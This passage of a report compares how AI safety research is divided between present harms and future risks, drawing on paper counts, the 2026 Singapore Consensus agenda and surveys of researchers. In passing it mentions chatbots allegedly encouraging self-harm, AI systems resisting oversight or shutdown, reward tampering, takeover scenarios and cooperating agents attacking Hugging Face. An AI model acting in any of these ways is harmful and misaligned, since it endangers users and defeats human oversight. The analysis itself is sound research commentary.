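Some of the gaps are too large to attribute to the search terms. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them, although Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with its bots, which had allegedly encouraged them to harm themselves. The researchers found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which companies use every day.

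### Whether lack of data explains the gap

Strauss and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to who has the data. Companies can see what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong, while outside researchers have to rely on press reports of incidents and a few collections of chats. Companies could publish their own studies, but they have a reason not to, because records that reveal bias, manipulation or leaks of private data might help people sue them.

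Lack of access to data can't be the whole explanation, because the companies have the data and still devote a smaller share of their papers to these topics than universities do. The argument about incentives fits the figures better. Company papers were twice as likely as university papers to deal with accuracy, and inaccurate answers drive customers away. They were only about a third as likely to deal with misinformation, which mostly hurts other people. This comparison rests on 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation, so it is suggestive at best.

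Universities also neglected topics they could have studied without any company's records. Anyone can test whether a model reproduces copyrighted text, and a psychologist can recruit volunteers to study whether they become attached to a chatbot. Academics may have preferred experiments that need only a model, since these are quicker and easier to publish at machine-learning conferences.

Companies probably do more than their published papers show, because a company can monitor misuse for years without writing about it. Companies do sometimes publish research on real use, such as OpenAI's study of 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, though its results reflected well on OpenAI's method.

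Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their records in stages. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand anything they needed. Companies that shared data would get some legal protection, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. All four researchers belong to the AI Disclosures Project, so their support for disclosure is unsurprising, but it would be easy to test whether they are right. A company could choose at random which qualified applicants get access, then see whether those applicants publish more research on deployment than the ones it turned away.

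Strauss and colleagues also blame the influence of people worried about existential risk, who they say treat the model itself as the source of danger. Their data can't establish this, because the categories record what researchers worked on and when in a model's life it applies, but not which harms they were worried about. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot not to encourage self-harm is doing alignment work before release to prevent a harm that already exists. Alignment also makes a product more pleasant to use.

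### A review that rejects the split

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that dividing safety research into near-term and long-term work oversimplifies it, because the two share vocabulary and technical problems. For example, researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, study how to make a system withstand hostile inputs, which is useful now. They also study how to make it accept correction or shutdown, which many people consider essential for more capable systems.

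The reviewers looked for research on every stage of a system's life, from design through deployment to decommissioning. Their database searches combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential safety papers. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a motive, or were too specific to one application, which left 383 to review.

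They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. Noisy data was the most common, followed by poor monitoring, systems built to the wrong specification, and weak control over what a system does. Next came dangerous trial and error during learning, hostile attacks, and conditions that change over time. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with theoretical work on machines that modify themselves or interfere with their own reward signals.

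The way they chose papers had a large effect on this ranking. Besides searching for "robust" and leaving out online forums, they didn't search for "fairness", "bias" or "privacy", so they probably missed much of the research on present harms. They also excluded papers about a single application, which left out much of the research that Strauss and colleagues say is scarce. For instance, a study of why one hospital's sepsis tool failed might well have been too specific to include.

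The review is good evidence that researchers with different worries often use the same methods. Its balance of papers depends on the search terms used, so it is a poor guide to how researchers divide their time.

### The Singapore research agenda

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting on 18 and 19 May to agree on what safety researchers should study. Academics and campaigners took part, as did staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The document covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, so it leaves out policy research and systems such as self-driving cars.

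The 2025 edition had three main areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The new edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other parts of society for failures and attacks that prevention doesn't stop. The participants added it because harm from misuse and malfunction had grown over the year. This brings the agenda closer to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that resilience should be the main defence.

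The priorities cover present harms, such as sexual images made without consent and chatbots that reinforce suicidal users' beliefs, and future ones, such as biological weapons and AI systems that resist oversight. But because the list includes concerns from nearly every group, it doesn't show what the participants would give up if money ran short.

The 2026 edition also has a companion report on agents, with ten principles for managing their risks. The first is least privilege, a rule from computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. Under this rule, a customer-service agent could read the account of the customer it is talking to, but nobody else's. Other principles include checks before deployment, monitoring while the agent runs, and a way for people to interrupt it. Under these principles, how much an agent may do alone depends on its task and how well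 people can supervise it, as well as the model's ability.

The participants acknowledged that the evidence for these principles is uneven and that multi-agent systems still need a lot of research. Two months later, hundreds of cooperating agents attacked Hugging Face. The participants also thought that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More research would do little about those cases, and the participants thought developers need stronger incentives to use the methods that already exist.

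### What researchers say they want

The longest-running evidence on researchers' opinions comes from four AI Impacts surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. The share who wanted safety research to have more priority was 49 per cent in 2016, 69 per cent in 2022 and, according to DailyAI, about 70 per cent in October 2023. It was 72 per cent in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. AI Impacts published those results in September 2026.

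Most of the increase in support for giving safety research more priority therefore came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, that support hardly changed, while safety's share of conference papers quadrupled. Respondents judged whether safety research should get more priority than it already had, so a steady 70 per cent may mean that many researchers thought the larger effort was still too small. They may also just have given the answer that sounded responsible.

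The small changes since 2022 mean little because the sample also changed. AI Impacts surveyed about 700 people from two venues in 2022 and 2,778 people from six venues in 2023. For the latest edition, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

People who care about AI risk may be more likely to answer a survey about it. But if 72 per cent of the tenth who replied want more safety research, a majority of everyone invited would want it as long as at least 48 per cent of the rest do. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, who publish less at these venues than they used to.

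Researchers can want more safety research without wanting more research on extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who reported the 2023 results, describe safety research as research aimed at minimising risks from AI, which fits the broad definition. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and about 70 per cent about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46 per cent were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

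The same researchers still took the worst outcomes seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent may still worry more about misinformation, which is almost certain to do some harm. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* therefore goes too far in suggesting that they aren't.

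Wording can make an even larger difference. The 2024 survey's estimate for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but its estimate for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of such framing effects in expert surveys generally.

Other experts are divided as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey on the chance of catastrophe before 2030. When asked to choose the top three of its 24 risks, 26.8 per cent of the experts included weapons and cyber attacks, 23.5 per cent the concentration of power and 22.1 per cent disinformation, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Even the most common choice was only about twice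 as common as the 12.5 per cent each risk would have received if the choices had been spread evenly.

These surveys all took place before the attack on Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which most researchers still saw the main dangers in how people use AI and how its spread affects society. But the poll had only 103 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

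### Disagreement among people who fear catastrophe

Even safety researchers who accept existential risk disagree about what to do. McLean interviewed 17 of them for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024 (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others feared extreme inequality or a slow collapse of human institutions. Asked about the field's mistakes, they mentioned insularity, relying too much on theory, supporting the leading AI companies and campaigning for a pause, but there was no consensus.

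The interviews also help explain why people who fear future systems spend so much time on current ones. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Two of the seven said that researchers should prepare for AI that resembles language models, however likely it is, because they can't yet study a design that doesn't exist but can study language models now.

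McLean warns that his sample isn't representative. Everyone he interviewed was at least partly convinced of existential risk, and many criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute was available. Some of these opinions will have changed since, but the interviews show that people concerned about extinction didn't all favour the same research programme.

### How practice compares with the five views

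Of the five views, the one that puts the main effort before release best matches what researchers do, since companies concentrate on alignment and testing. But its supporters also want better isolation and monitoring inside laboratories, and the main conferences have accepted only nine papers on control. Supporters of capability thresholds consider testing just as important, but only a small minority of the conferences' safety papers test for dangerous abilities. People who think safety depends on how a model is used would find little of the deployment research they want, although the Singapore agenda has moved closer to their view.

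*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have abandoned the subject or taken LeCun's advice to wait, because safety papers at the three main conferences increased nearly thirtyfold over the same years. If the papers counted in *Whose Safety?* increased at a similar rate, about as many on agent foundations appeared in 2025 as in 2020, and newcomers may just have chosen other subjects.

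People who would prioritize present harms have their own research field, AI ethics, which counts of safety papers mostly omit. *Whose Safety?* finds that the share of ethics papers on fairness has stayed near 40 per cent, and the share on privacy near 22 per cent. Work on governance and accountability appears mainly at specialist ethics conferences and rarely at the large machine-learning ones, so counting only papers at the large conferences underestimates how much research addresses present harms.

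Even a complete count wouldn't measure priority, because it would give a student's week of prompt experiments the same weight as the eight-week biology trial. The result also depends on whether one counts papers or citations. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues studied, the universities wrote more than twice as many papers on generative AI as the companies, but the companies' papers received about one and a half times as many citations.

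Priority also depends on what remains to be done. The Singapore participants thought the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images was comparatively mature, and that the main challenges were agreeing on standards, getting companies to adopt them, and building safeguards that users can't easily remove. Additional funding might therefore do more good if spent on common standards than on more papers, even if few papers exist on the subject.
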